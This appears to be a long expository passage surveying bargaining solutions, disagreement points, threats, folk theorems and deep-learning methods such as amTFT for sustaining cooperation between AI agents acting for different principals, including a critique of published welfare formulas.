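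Restricting agents to deterministic policies also separates the payoff an agent can guarantee itself from the lowest payoff to which the other agent can hold it. The two are equal when policies can be random. With a deterministic policy, agent 1 can guarantee itself only 0. But if agent 2's policy is deterministic and agent 1 knows what agent 2 will do, agent 1 can match that choice and get at least 2. By the same reasoning, agent 2 can get at least 1. Principals who restrict themselves to deterministic policies would therefore have to specify whether they mean the payoffs agents can guarantee themselves, (0, 0), or the lowest payoffs a punisher can impose, (2, 1). The distinction matters in practice for deep Q-learning agents, whose policies are normally deterministic unless their designers add randomness.

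### The value of independent learning

To estimate the other candidate, researchers train two agents together, each on its own reward, and average their payoffs over many runs. The average depends on how the agents are paired for testing. Suppose half the runs end with both agents always choosing B and half with both always choosing S. If each agent plays the partner it trained with (self-play), the average is (3, 1.5), which is already Pareto-optimal, so there would be nothing to bargain over. If each agent plays a partner from a randomly chosen run (cross-play), the two match only half the time and the average falls to (1.5, 0.75). Principals who build their agents separately should use the cross-play average.

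The estimated disagreement point also depends on the learning algorithm. Even the size of the network could change it, as it changed how aggressive agents were in Gathering. A principal can exploit this dependence. If agent 2's principal enters a "learner" that always plays S, agent 1's algorithm will learn to play S too. The estimated disagreement point is then (2, 2), and the only agreement that leaves agent 2 no worse off is to play S in every round.

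Independent learning doesn't guarantee a payoff either. Suppose two learners both choose S half the time and choose different options the rest of the time, so that each averages 1. Agent 1 could have guaranteed itself 4/3 by randomising, so its principal has a good reason to reject (1, 1) as the disagreement point. Agent 2's principal has a good reason to prefer (1, 1) to the payoffs the agents can guarantee themselves.

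The table shows how the agreed values depend on this choice.

| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(0, 0)**: guaranteed by deterministic policies | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) | (4, 1) |
| **(4/3, 2/3)**: guaranteed by random policies | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) | (22/9, 16/9) | (4, 1) |
| **(1, 1)**: independent learners that meet on S half the time | (2.5, 1.75) | (2.8, 1.6) | (2, 2) | (4, 1) |

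The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are the same in the first two rows because agent 1's fallback rises by twice as much as agent 2's. One point for agent 2 trades against two for agent 1 along the frontier, so neither agent's position improves relative to the other's. The egalitarian solution weights both agents' points equally, so it moves in favour of agent 1, to about (2.44, 1.78). In the third row, agent 2 has the relatively better fallback, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give it more than 1.5, though they differ from each other for the first time in this game. The utilitarian solution stays at (4, 1), which in the third row gives agent 2 no gain.

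### Claiming a better fallback

A principal can also misreport its disagreement value. Suppose both disagreement values are 0, but agent 2's principal claims that its value is 1. The Nash solution moves from (3, 1.5) to (2, 2). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves less, to about (2.67, 1.67). If instead only agent 1's principal lies, claiming a value of 2, the Nash solution moves to (4, 1).

If both make these claims, the Nash solution returns to (3, 1.5) and neither gains from lying. But each would lose by being honest while the other lied, so both have a reason to keep lying. Larger lies can prevent an agreement. If the principals claim 3 and 1.75, no outcome satisfies both, and they may end up with nothing even though any agreement would have made both better off.

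Using security values makes such lies harder, because each principal can calculate the other's value from the rules of the game and the rewards, if it knows them. Stastny and colleagues, like Clifton and Riché, assume in their experiments that each agent knows the other's rewards. But companies whose systems negotiate with each other will often have reasons to keep those rewards private.

Lying about rewards can have the same effect as lying about the fallback. Suppose agent 2's principal claims that B is worth 0 to it instead of 1, while S is still worth 2. The declared outcomes are then (4, 0) and (2, 2), and the Nash solution is to choose S in every round, as it was when the principal claimed a disagreement value of 1. The rule's invariance to rescaling doesn't prevent this, because the lie changes how much better B is than no agreement, relative to S.

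### Bargaining with private information

Economists model private information by giving each party several possible types. Suppose agent 2 is equally likely to be a type that values B at 1 or a type that values B at 0, and only its principal knows which. Both types value S at 2 and failure at 0. If agent 1 knew the type, the Nash solution would be S half the time with the first type and always S with the second. The first type therefore has an incentive to pretend to be the second.

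Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, extended the Nash solution to this problem. Their solution maximises a generalised Nash product over the payoffs that the parties can reach in certain stable equilibria of a bargaining game. When all types accept the same deal, the version described in the 1989 review by Binmore and colleagues includes each type's gain in the product, raised to the power of that type's probability. Here the agents would choose the probability p of playing S that maximises

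(4 − 2p) · (1 + p)^½ · (2p)^½

The maximum is at p ≈ 0.84. Agent 2 gets this deal whichever type it is, so it cannot gain by lying about its type. But the deal depends on how probable each type is. If the probability of the type that values B at 0 were only one in ten, p would fall to about 0.61. Agent 2's principal would therefore try to convince the other side that this type is common.

*Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) proposed a different generalisation based on three axioms, one of which concerns what should happen if a randomly chosen party could dictate the outcome. The paper belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which people do best by reporting their private information honestly.

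Getting agents to report honestly can lower their payoffs, as the same example shows. Both types of agent 2 like S better than B, so if two reports lead to different amounts of S and the agents always match, both types will make the report that leads to more S. To separate the types, a rule has to attach a penalty to that report. For example, the rule could use the usual coin toss between B and S when agent 2 claims to value B at 1. When agent 2 claims to value B at 0, the rule could prescribe S in three quarters of the rounds and a deliberate mismatch in the rest. An agent that values B at 1 then gets 1.5 from either report, so it has no reason to lie. An agent that values B at 0 gets 1.5 by telling the truth and only 1 by lying. But whenever agent 2 values B at 0, the agents waste a quarter of their rounds.

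Sometimes no rule can prevent conflict. Clifton describes a 2011 result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay about two countries that do not know each other's military strength. A peaceful settlement that either side is free to reject exists only if war is costly enough, because the settlement has to satisfy the strongest possible type of each country. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 1, and the strongest type on each side expects to win with probability 0.6. Each then demands at least 0.6 minus its cost of war. The two minimum demands add up to 1 or less only if war costs each side at least 0.1.

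This analysis assumes that the countries agree on how likely each type is and on how strength determines the chance of winning. If they don't, they have to bargain over those estimates first, and Clifton points out that this could lead to a regress of bargaining problems. A third party could estimate the figures from public data, but both sides would have to trust that party. The costs of conflict are likely to be private too, and an agreed prior over those costs may be especially unrealistic.

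### Investing in threats

Even when neither principal has private information, each can gain by making disagreement worse for the other. Suppose the disagreement point is (4/3, 2/3), and each principal can buy a capability outside the game that would reduce the other's disagreement value to 0. The Nash solution gives the following values before subtracting the cost of the purchase.

| | Agent 2's principal does not buy | Agent 2's principal buys |
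|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's principal does not buy** | 3, 1.5 | 2.33, 1.83 |
| **Agent 1's principal buys** | 3.67, 1.17 | 3, 1.5 |

Buying the capability raises agent 1's value by 2/3 and agent 2's by 1/3, whatever the other principal does. If it costs less than these gains, both principals buy it. They then get the same deal as before, minus what they spent, so the purchase is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The utilitarian rule removes this incentive because it ignores the disagreement point, but a party with a strong threat can still reject that rule.

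Threats are more dangerous when the parties can commit to them in advance. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which each driver wants to be the first to throw out the steering wheel. The resulting commitment race could lead AI systems or their overseers to make threats as early as possible, before they know what the other side has done. If the two sides commit to incompatible demands, both have to carry out their threats.

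As a remedy, Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which an agent threatens its counterpart only if the counterpart refuses a specified division. This again requires a fallback, for which Clifton suggests each side's expected payoff in Chicken's mixed equilibrium. With the payoffs in the agenda, 0 if neither commits, 1 and −1 if only one does, and −10 each if both do, each side commits one time in ten and expects −0.1. A bargaining solution then selects one of the divisions that both prefer to this fallback. But the agents will still carry out their threats if they use different bargaining solutions, and may do so if their estimates of the payoffs differ even slightly.

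Another proposal, surrogate goals, is meant to make carried-out threats harmless to the target. In Clifton's example, the target loses 5 and the threatener gains 5 if the target gives in. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. The target can deploy a representative that treats some other outcome, which the target itself does not care about, as just as bad as the original threat being carried out. If the threatener would lose only 1.9 by bringing about that outcome, it should threaten that instead, and the target then loses nothing if the threat is carried out.

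The threatener has to believe that the representative will respond as if the new goal were real, which is difficult to show when an AI system's goals are hard to identify. The representative also has to give in about as often as the target would have, and the target still loses 5 when it does. Surrogate goals could therefore prevent the worst damage without reducing the threatener's bargaining advantage.

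## Punishing defectors: from repeated games to deep learning agents, 1971 to 2018

Two principals who have agreed on a division still need a reason to keep to it, because either agent may gain by deviating. In a repeated game, each agent can deter this by making its future behaviour depend on what its partner has done, so that a partner that deviates loses more later than it gains now. Game theorists knew this long before anyone trained a neural network to play such games.

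### How a threat sustains an agreement

Suppose agent 2 plays grim trigger in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates until agent 1 defects, then defects forever. If agent 1 always cooperates, it gets −1 in every round, for a discounted total of −1/(1 − γ). If it defects from the start, it gets 0 in the first round and −2 in each later round, for a discounted total of −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ ≥ ½. With γ = 0.96, agent 1 gets −25 by cooperating and −48 by defecting.

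More generally, let g be what a player gains by deviating once, and ℓ what it then loses in every later round. The threat deters the deviation if

g ≤ ℓ · γ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.96, the right-hand side is 24ℓ, so a mild punishment can outweigh a large temptation. As γ approaches 1, any punishment that leaves the deviator worse off in the long run is enough.

The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before it appeared in print, as Borgs, Chayes and colleagues explain in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007). An agent's punishment value is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold it, which equals its security value when policies can be random. The infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium for every pair of average payoffs that the players can reach by following some schedule of actions and that gives each player more than its punishment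 value. In this equilibrium, both players follow the schedule, and if one deviates, the other switches permanently to the strategy that holds the deviator to its punishment value.

In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that players care only about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds, so a gain in a single round makes no difference to them. Players who discount the future must be patient enough for the inequality above to hold.

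James Friedman's 1971 version covers players who discount future payoffs, and it uses a milder threat. After a deviation, both players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. This threat can sustain any outcome that both prefer to that equilibrium, and it is credible because neither player can gain by abandoning the punishment on its own. Harsher punishments may also hurt the punisher, which gives it a reason to stop. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed how two patient players can make such punishments credible. Both punish for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperation, and the punishment restarts if either player fails to do its part.

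In a stochastic game, a deviation can also change the state. An agent that breaks an agreement once to seize a resource might then be permanently safe from punishment. Prajit Dutta's folk theorem for stochastic games (1995) excludes such cases by requiring, among other things, that the long-run payoffs available to the players and their punishment values do not depend on the starting state.

The folk theorem does not help principals choose a division. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, the punishment values are (4/3, 2/3) if the agents can randomise. Every division on the line from (4, 1) to (2, 2) gives both agents more than these values, so sufficiently patient agents can sustain the utilitarian outcome, the egalitarian one, or any division in between.

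### Mistakes and forgiveness

Grim trigger works only if nobody makes a mistake. If each agent wrongly concludes in 1% of rounds that its partner has defected, at least one of them makes this mistake in about 2% of rounds, so cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average and never returns.

A shorter punishment can deter just as well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deviator gains one point by defecting, then loses one point relative to cooperation in each round of mutual defection. With γ = 0.96, one round of punishment is not quite enough, since the loss discounted to the time of the deviation is only 0.96. Two rounds are enough, with a discounted loss of 0.96 + 0.92 = 1.88. If the agents punish for two rounds and then return to cooperating, the same false alarms waste only about 4% of rounds.

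Tit-for-tat is forgiving in principle, but two players who both use it can get stuck. If one defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies that one, and they keep taking turns defecting until another mistake interrupts them. Meanwhile, each averages −1.5 per round instead of the −1 they would get from mutual cooperation.

The best-known evidence for forgiveness comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported in 1980. Entrants submitted programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 14 in the first tournament and 62 in the second, and every program played every other. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both times. In the first tournament, the eight entries that never defected first took the top eight places, and those that never stopped retaliating ranked lowest among the eight. The right amount of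 forgiveness depended on the competition. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second, but other programs exploited its slowness to retaliate and it came 24th.

### Computing the agreement and the threat

The folk theorem also shows how to construct an equilibrium, and Littman and Stone (2005) turned that construction into an algorithm in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*. For two players who repeat a matrix game and care about their average payoff, the algorithm finds equilibrium strategies that a finite-state machine can carry out. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the game, whereas computer scientists believe that no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of every one-shot two-player game that quickly.

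Repetition makes the problem easier because the players do not need to find policies that are best responses to each other. They can pick any schedule that benefits both and then compute a threat against each player. The threat against player 1 is found by solving a zero-sum game in which player 2 tries only to minimise player 1's payoff, and fast methods for such games have existed for decades.

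This shortcut fails with three or more players. Borgs and colleagues showed that even approximating a player's punishment value is then computationally hard, and that finding any equilibrium of the repeated game is as hard as finding one in a one-shot game with one player fewer. Their proof takes a hard two-player game and adds an onlooker, the kibitzer, who names one of the players and an alternative action for that player. The only payoffs are transfers between the two: the player pays the kibitzer the difference if the alternative would have earned more, and the kibitzer pays the player if it would have earned less. The two original players can prevent the kibitzer from profiting only by playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and finding one is the hard problem the shortcut was meant to avoid. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) gives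 a fast algorithm for more than two players, but only by assuming that the players have limited computing power and that public-key encryption is secure.

Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, kept to two players and replaced the matrix with a stochastic game. Each round is now a whole game that starts from the same state, and after every step the round ends with probability 1 − γ. Their target is the egalitarian solution, with the security values as the disagreement point. The algorithm has four stages:

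1. It solves two zero-sum games, one for each agent. Each solution gives the agent's security value and the attack strategy with which the other agent can hold it to that value.
2. It computes the joint behaviour that is best for agent 1 and the joint behaviour that is best for agent 2, treating the two agents as a single decision-maker.
3. If neither of these is already the egalitarian solution, it searches between them. It finds the weights at which the two current candidates have the same weighted total, and then the joint behaviour that maximises this total. The result replaces one of the candidates, and the search repeats until it finds no improvement or reaches the required accuracy.
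4. It has the agents alternate between the last two candidates in the proportion that gives both the same gain over their security values. The attack strategies serve as threats.

In the Bach or Stravinsky game, the search starts with (4, 1) and (2, 2). They tie when agent 1's payoff has weight 1/3 and agent 2's has weight 2/3. No other outcome has a higher weighted total, so the search stops. With security values of (4/3, 2/3), the agents must choose S in seven rounds out of nine to gain equally.

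The search takes more steps in larger games, but each step at least halves the area where a better point could lie, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

Munoz de Cote and Littman tested the algorithm on small grids, where a player earned 100 points for reaching a goal and usually lost 1 for each move. Their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has a shared goal in the centre and a private goal for each player further away. Each player does better by heading for the centre whatever the other does, but both do better if both go to their private goals. Players who defended against the worst case went for the centre and averaged 46.5 points. The algorithm gave each player 88.8, using a scheme its designers had not expected. One player walks to the shared goal and waits beside it until the other has reached its private goal, which saves a move, and they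 swap roles in the next round. In a version of Chicken, a rival algorithm gave one player 88.3 and the other 43.7, while Munoz de Cote and Littman's gave each player 83.6.

Polynomial time doesn't help much when the number of states is enormous. The algorithm needs the exact rules of the game and both reward functions, and it must compute values for every state. Even on these grids, Munoz de Cote and Littman raised the penalty for a move from 1 to 10 in one game because the original penalty would have required many more states. A table can still hold the roughly 32,000 positions of the Coin Game on a 5×5 grid, but a video game that an agent plays from screen pixels has far too many.

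### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich replaced these exact calculations with neural networks in a method they called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), after Markov games, another name for stochastic games. They also changed the problem from a repeated game, where an agent can punish in the next round, to a single long game with an unknown partner, where the agent has to punish during the game.

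The agent's cooperative policy comes from a pair of agents trained on the sum of both rewards, and its punishment policy from a pair trained on each agent's own reward, as in the Coin Game experiment. An agent can punish its partner without attacking it. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that in a trading relationship, the safe policy may simply be to stop trading.

During play, the agent keeps an account of what its partner has gained by deviating. Let Q2(s, a) be the total reward the partner can expect if it takes action a in state s and both agents cooperate afterwards. When the partner takes action a2, the agent adds a debit to the account:

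D = Q2(s, a2) − Q2(s, c2)

where c2 is the action the cooperative policy would have chosen for the partner. To estimate D, the agent simulates many copies of the game from the current state. In half of them the partner takes a2, in the other half it takes c2, and both agents then cooperate. The debit is the difference between the partner's average rewards in the two halves. A harmless detour in the Coin Game produces a debit near zero, since it barely changes how many coins the partner will collect, while a stolen coin produces a positive one.

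The agent cooperates as long as the account stays below a threshold. When the account rises above the threshold, the agent switches to its punishment policy for k steps, resets the account to zero and returns to cooperation. It chooses k by simulation, so that k steps of mutual defection reduce the partner's payoff by more than α times the accumulated debit, where α is greater than 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.96, a single defection produces a debit of 1. If α is 1.5, two rounds of punishment are enough, since they reduce the partner's payoff by 1.96, discounted to the first punished round. If α is 3, the agent has to punish for four rounds, which reduces the partner's payoff by 3.77.

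In the Coin Game, mutual defection lowers each player's score by about 66 points over a whole game. If this loss builds up evenly, an agent could cancel a defector's one-point gain by punishing for roughly 1.5% of the game, and slightly longer to satisfy α.

A high threshold protects cooperative partners from errors in the estimated debits, but it also lets a partner gain a little by defecting before punishment starts. A high α makes defection less attractive but makes a mistaken punishment more harmful to both sides. Unlike tit-for-tat, the method resumes cooperation after a punishment even if the partner did not cooperate during it, so two such agents do not get stuck in alternating retaliation.

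Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that the idealised method gives a partner no reason to deviate. Let d\* be the most that any single action could gain the partner, in any state, when both agents otherwise cooperate. Their condition is that, in every state,

V2(both cooperate) − V2(both defect) > d\*/γ

If this condition holds, the partner does best by cooperating while the agent cooperates and defecting while it punishes. The proof relies on the fact that, in such problems, a policy is optimal if no single change of action improves it. In the cooperative phase, the partner gains at most d\* by deviating. Punishment starts one step later, which is why the condition divides by γ, but a long enough punishment still reduces the partner's return by more than d\*. In the punishment phase, Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that defecting is the partner's best reply, however long the phase lasts. They also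 assume exact policies and values, no noise, and interchangeable cooperative policies. Trained networks meet these assumptions only approximately.

They tested the method in the Coin Game and in a modified version of the Atari game Pong, in which a player gets 1 point for scoring and its opponent loses 2. Cooperative Pong players hit the ball gently back and forth so that nobody scores. The comparison agent used grim trigger, adapted to a single game. It defects forever once its partner takes any action other than the one the agent's own cooperative policy would have chosen. The table gives average scores, the player's first and the partner's second.

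| Player | Partner | Coin Game | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **amTFT** | always cooperates | 69, 65 | 0, −4 |
| **amTFT** | always defects | −14, 32 | −11, −4 |
| **amTFT** | amTFT | 63, 63 | −2, −2 |
| **Grim trigger** | always cooperates | 109, −56 | 8, −21 |
| **Grim trigger** | always defects | 2, 3 | −7, −6 |
| **Grim trigger** | grim trigger | 2, 2 | −7, −7 |

In the Coin Game, a partner of amTFT scores 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting, so it does better to cooperate. Two amTFT agents do almost as well together as two unconditional cooperators, who score 68 each. Grim trigger is indistinguishable from constant defection. It lowers the score of a partner that has done nothing wrong by 109 points, because two cooperative players rarely choose exactly the same moves and grim trigger treats any difference as defection. Most of amTFT's advantage over grim trigger comes from judging actions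 by how much the partner gains from them.

The Pong results are weaker. Lerer and Peysakhovich's summary reports that amTFT's partner gains 2.5 points by cooperating rather than defecting, but their full table gives the partner −4 whether it cooperates or defects. According to the table, then, amTFT removes the incentive to defect but doesn't create one to cooperate.

Even in the Coin Game, a constant defector scores 32 points against an amTFT agent, compared with 2 against another defector. The agent forgives the defector after every punishment, and the defector then steals again. In an endless game, this cycle would repeat forever. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment, which moves the method partway back towards grim trigger.

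A partner that keeps learning may find weaknesses that a fixed defector misses. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore trained new selfish agents in the Coin Game, each against a partner with a fixed policy. The new agents learned to steal from an unconditional cooperator but to cooperate with an amTFT agent, and with amTFT both players ended up with more points than when the fixed partner always defected. This setting is the closest to what a principal cares about, since the result shows that deploying amTFT can benefit even a principal with no concern for the other side. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to repeat the experiment in Pong, but training was too unstable.

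The method requires the agent to see the state and its partner's actions, know the partner's reward function, and have a simulator that can start from any position and run many times at each step. A network that predicts Q2 can replace the simulator, but small biases in its predictions add up in the account over a long game. The predictions must also be accurate in situations that cooperative players never reach. In the Coin Game, networks trained only on cooperative play had hardly any examples of one player taking the other's coins, which is the event they needed to evaluate. Extra training on a mixture of cooperative, selfish and random behaviour produced a usable network, though it still maintained cooperation less well than simulation did.

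### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

An agent often cannot see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer addressed this case later in 2017, in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*. In one of their games, two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake, and neither can see the other side. Young fish appear near one agent and mature as they swim across to the other, and mature fish are worth more. An agent cooperates by leaving the young fish for its partner. If the partner doesn't cooperate, the agent will notice that few mature fish arrive.

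Their agent uses the same two kinds of policies as amTFT but a much simpler rule for switching between them. It cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold and defects while it is below. The threshold lies between what the agent would earn if both cooperated and what it would earn by cooperating with a defector. The agent does not need to see its partner's actions or simulate the alternatives to each one.

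In the Coin Game, a cooperator gets 68 points per game with another cooperator and −56 with a defector, so a punishment threshold halfway between these scores is 6. A partner that knew this could steal half the time without ever being punished, earning about 88 points and leaving the agent with 6. Raising the threshold to 60 reduces the partner's possible gain to less than 3 points, but it also makes the agent more likely to mistake bad luck for theft. Two cooperators collect about 136 coins per game, and if each coin is equally likely to be either colour, a player will end below 60 points in about 7% of games even with a partner that never steals. The average fluctuates even more early on, when the agent has collected only a few coins.

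The agent also forgives differently from amTFT, which returns to cooperation after a fixed time whatever the partner does. If the partner keeps defecting, mutual defection earns the agent only 2 points per game, so its average stays below either threshold and it keeps defecting. If the partner goes back to cooperating, the agent continues to take the partner's coins until its average has recovered, so the partner has to make up the agent's losses before the agent cooperates again.

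Peysakhovich and Lerer also examined a version of Pong in which conceding a point usually loses the player nothing but occasionally loses a lot. The rule did worse there than amTFT, which looks at the partner's actions. If a player loses 20 points one time in ten instead of 2 points every time, the expected loss is the same, but after ten conceded points there is still a 35% chance that the player has lost nothing. An agent that looks only at its rewards would then notice no harm. It could also punish a partner that had scored by accident, because of a single unlucky loss.

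### A trained detector of defection

A third way to recognise defection is to train a classifier on examples of it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) did this in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, and also replaced the choice between cooperating and punishing with a continuous scale.

The experiments used two games. One is a version of Gathering in which two hits with the beam remove an agent from the map for 20 frames. The other, Apple-Pear, contains one apple and one pear. The blue agent gets 1 point for the apple and 0.5 for the pear, the red agent gets the reverse, and an agent loses 0.01 points with every move. Cooperative agents leave each other's favourite fruit alone.

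Wang and colleagues first trained a cooperative policy and a defecting policy for each agent. They then blended the two. At a cooperation degree of w, an agent chooses each action with probability

w · (cooperative policy's probability) + (1 − w) · (defecting policy's probability)

This gives a range of behaviour from two trained policies. The values of w only rank the policies by how cooperative they are, so an agent with w = 0.6 is more cooperative than one with w = 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

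The detector is a recurrent neural network that takes a sequence of game states and estimates how cooperative the partner is. Wang and colleagues trained it only on examples of full cooperation and full defection, yet its output rose almost linearly with w when they tested it on the blends in between. It needed sequences of only three to eight states in Apple-Pear but 40 to 70 in Gathering, because the main sign of defection in Gathering is how often the partner fires its beam.

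During play, the agent smooths the detector's estimates over time and sets its own cooperation degree slightly above the result. Without this bonus, two agents that started by defecting would correctly identify each other as defectors and keep defecting. With a bonus of 0.1 and a perfect detector, they would climb from 0 to full cooperation in about ten adjustments. Against a partner that never cooperates, the agent would stay at 0.1 and lose little.

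Smoothing prevents a single wrong estimate from causing retaliation, but it makes the agent slower to react. In Gathering, each new estimate had a weight of 2%, so the agent needed about 34 updates to adjust halfway to a sudden change in its partner's behaviour.

When two of these agents played each other, they reached full cooperation from every combination of starting policies, including mutual defection. Wang and colleagues also matched the agent with a partner that switched at intervals between full cooperation and full defection. The agent earned more than an unconditional cooperator would have, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had always defected. The detector became less accurate when the partner switched quickly.

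These tests leave out the incentive that punishment is supposed to create. The partner switched on a fixed schedule and never reacted to the agent, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma the agent would have earned the most by always defecting. The results show that the agent limits its losses, but not that it would persuade a self-interested partner to cooperate. Wang and colleagues do not prove this theoretically either. They also tested the agent against the same partner policies they had used to generate the detector's training data. A separately trained partner might cooperate or cheat in ways that do not appear in that data.

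In return, the agent needs less information during play than amTFT. It sees only the sequence of game states, not the partner's actions or rewards, and it does not need a simulator. The designer still needs access to the game and to both reward functions during training.

### The sum of rewards as the default target

All three methods define cooperation by adding up the agents' rewards, though in Gathering, Wang and colleagues trained each cooperative agent on its own reward plus half of its partner's. They trained the agents separately because an apple is worth the same to both, and they feared that joint training on a weighted total could leave one agent with all the apples. Even with equal weights, the total is the same no matter which agent collects them.

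None of the three papers gives a general argument for using the sum. Lerer and Peysakhovich call it natural for symmetric games like theirs, and add that a designer could replace it by changing only the reward used to train the cooperative policies. The choice matters little in a symmetric game where cooperation also divides the gains equally.

In an asymmetric game, maximising the sum of payoffs may select an outcome that no punishment can enforce. This happens in one of Munoz de Cote and Littman's grid games. In one joint behaviour, the players get 32.13 and 42.13, for a total of 74.26. In another, player 2 steps aside so that player 1 can reach a nearby goal, and they get 85 and −10, for a total of 75. Maximising the sum selects the second, but player 2 can guarantee itself 0 by standing still, so no threat can make it accept −10 in every round, and the condition in the amTFT theorem fails.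 The egalitarian solution uses the second behaviour in only about a tenth of the rounds and gives each player 37.2. Its total is almost the same, and both players have something to lose by breaking the agreement.

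## The general scheme sketched in 2020

Lerer and Peysakhovich noted that a designer could replace the sum of rewards with another objective and leave the rest of their method unchanged. In January 2020, Clifton's research agenda generalised every part of the method. Its Example 5.1.1 takes the target from bargaining theory and the threat from the theory of repeated games, and treats the deep-learning agents of 2017 and 2018 as special cases. The example is a sketch, without experiments or proofs.

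### From bargaining to deployment

The sketch has two agents. At step t, agent i receives an observation oi(t), takes the action ai(t) = πi(oi(t)) and gets a reward ri(t). Before deployment, the principals (or the agents themselves) can simulate any pair of policies to see what values it would produce. They then do four things:

1. They agree on a welfare function w(π1, π2), and on a disagreement point if w needs one.
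2. They find the cooperative policies, which are the pair that maximises it: (c1, c2) = argmax w(π1, π2).
3. They give each agent a switching rule χ, which takes the agent's observation history Hi(t) and returns 1 for "switch" or 0 for "stay".
4. They give each agent a punishment policy.

Agent 1 plays c1 as long as its rule returns 0 and switches to its punishment policy when the rule returns 1. The sketch does not specify when an agent should go back to cooperating, so punishment can be permanent or temporary.

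Because c1 depends only on the current observation, everything the agent remembers about its partner has to go into the switching rule. This limits which agreements the principals can choose. In the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, for example, agents can take turns only if their observations include something that changes from round to round, such as the round number.

The simulator gives the principals a common set of facts to use in bargaining. Clifton illustrates the benefit with a case from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two countries dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1, the first country would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The expected payoff from fighting is then 0.5 for the first country and 0.3 for the second. If both trust a simulator in which the first country wins 60% of the time, they can run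 it once and give the territory to the winner. This raises their expected payoffs to 0.6 and 0.4, because they avoid the losses from war.

Several pairs of policies may maximise w equally well. In the Coin Game, for example, a player can often reach a coin of its own colour by more than one route. If each principal computed a maximiser separately, each agent could expect moves that the other does not make. Principals can avoid this by choosing the policies together and exchanging the trained networks.

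### The welfare functions as printed

The agenda lists a formula for each of the four bargaining solutions. Stastny and colleagues published a revised list in 2021.

| Solution | 2020 formula | 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | (V1 − d1)·(V2 − d2) | the same |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | V1² + V2², if (V1 − d1)/(V2 − d2) equals (V1\* − d1)/(V2\* − d2); otherwise minus infinity | the absolute difference between these two ratios, among Pareto-optimal profiles |
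| **Egalitarian** | min{V1 − d1, V2 − d2} | the same, among Pareto-optimal profiles |
| **Utilitarian** | V1 + V2 | the same |

The 2020 formula for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is wrong for some games. Its condition correctly restricts the choice to the line from the disagreement point towards the ideal point, where the solution should be the outcome that is best for both agents. The formula selects the outcome with the largest sum of squares, which is the same outcome if all the values are positive. But the square of a negative number grows as the number falls, so with negative values the formula can select the worse end of the line.

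This happens in the agenda's Prisoner's Dilemma. With d = (−2, −2) and an ideal point of (0, 0), the line contains the outcomes that give both agents the same value. Mutual cooperation gives (−1, −1) and scores 2. If the agents defect together in 99 rounds out of 100, they get (−1.99, −1.99) and score 7.92. The score rises towards 8 as they approach permanent mutual defection, where both gains are zero and the ratio is undefined. Adding 3 to every reward leaves the incentives unchanged, but mutual cooperation then gives (2, 2) and has the highest score. Adding a constant does not change which outcome the real Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects.

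Maximising V1 + V2 on the same line would correct this error, but the agents may be unable to reach any outcome on that line. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game with d = (0, 0), the ratio has to be 2, but it is 4 if both always choose B and 1 if both always choose S. Without turn-taking or a shared signal, no policy profile satisfies the condition, so the formula cannot rank the profiles. An infinite penalty is also of little use in training because it doesn't show a learning algorithm which changes would bring it closer to the line.

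A more robust formula maximises the smaller of the two agents' fractional gains:

min{ (V1 − d1)/(V1\* − d1), (V2 − d2)/(V2\* − d2) }

This gives mutual cooperation ½ and mutual defection 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Bach or Stravinsky, it gives always choosing B and always choosing S ½ each, and the principals can then break the tie.

The 2021 formula solves the problem with negative values by considering only Pareto-optimal profiles, but it has the wrong sign. The difference between the ratios is zero at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so agents should minimise it, whereas they maximise the other three functions. In Bach or Stravinsky, the difference is 0 for the fair coin toss and 2 for always choosing B, so an agent that maximised it would choose B.

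Even with the sign corrected, the result can depend on which agent comes first. If the only options are always B and always S, the differences are 2 and 1, so S is chosen. Swapping the agents inverts the ratios, so the differences become ¼ and ½, and B is chosen. These errors did not affect Stastny and colleagues' experiments, which used the utilitarian function and one that penalises inequality.

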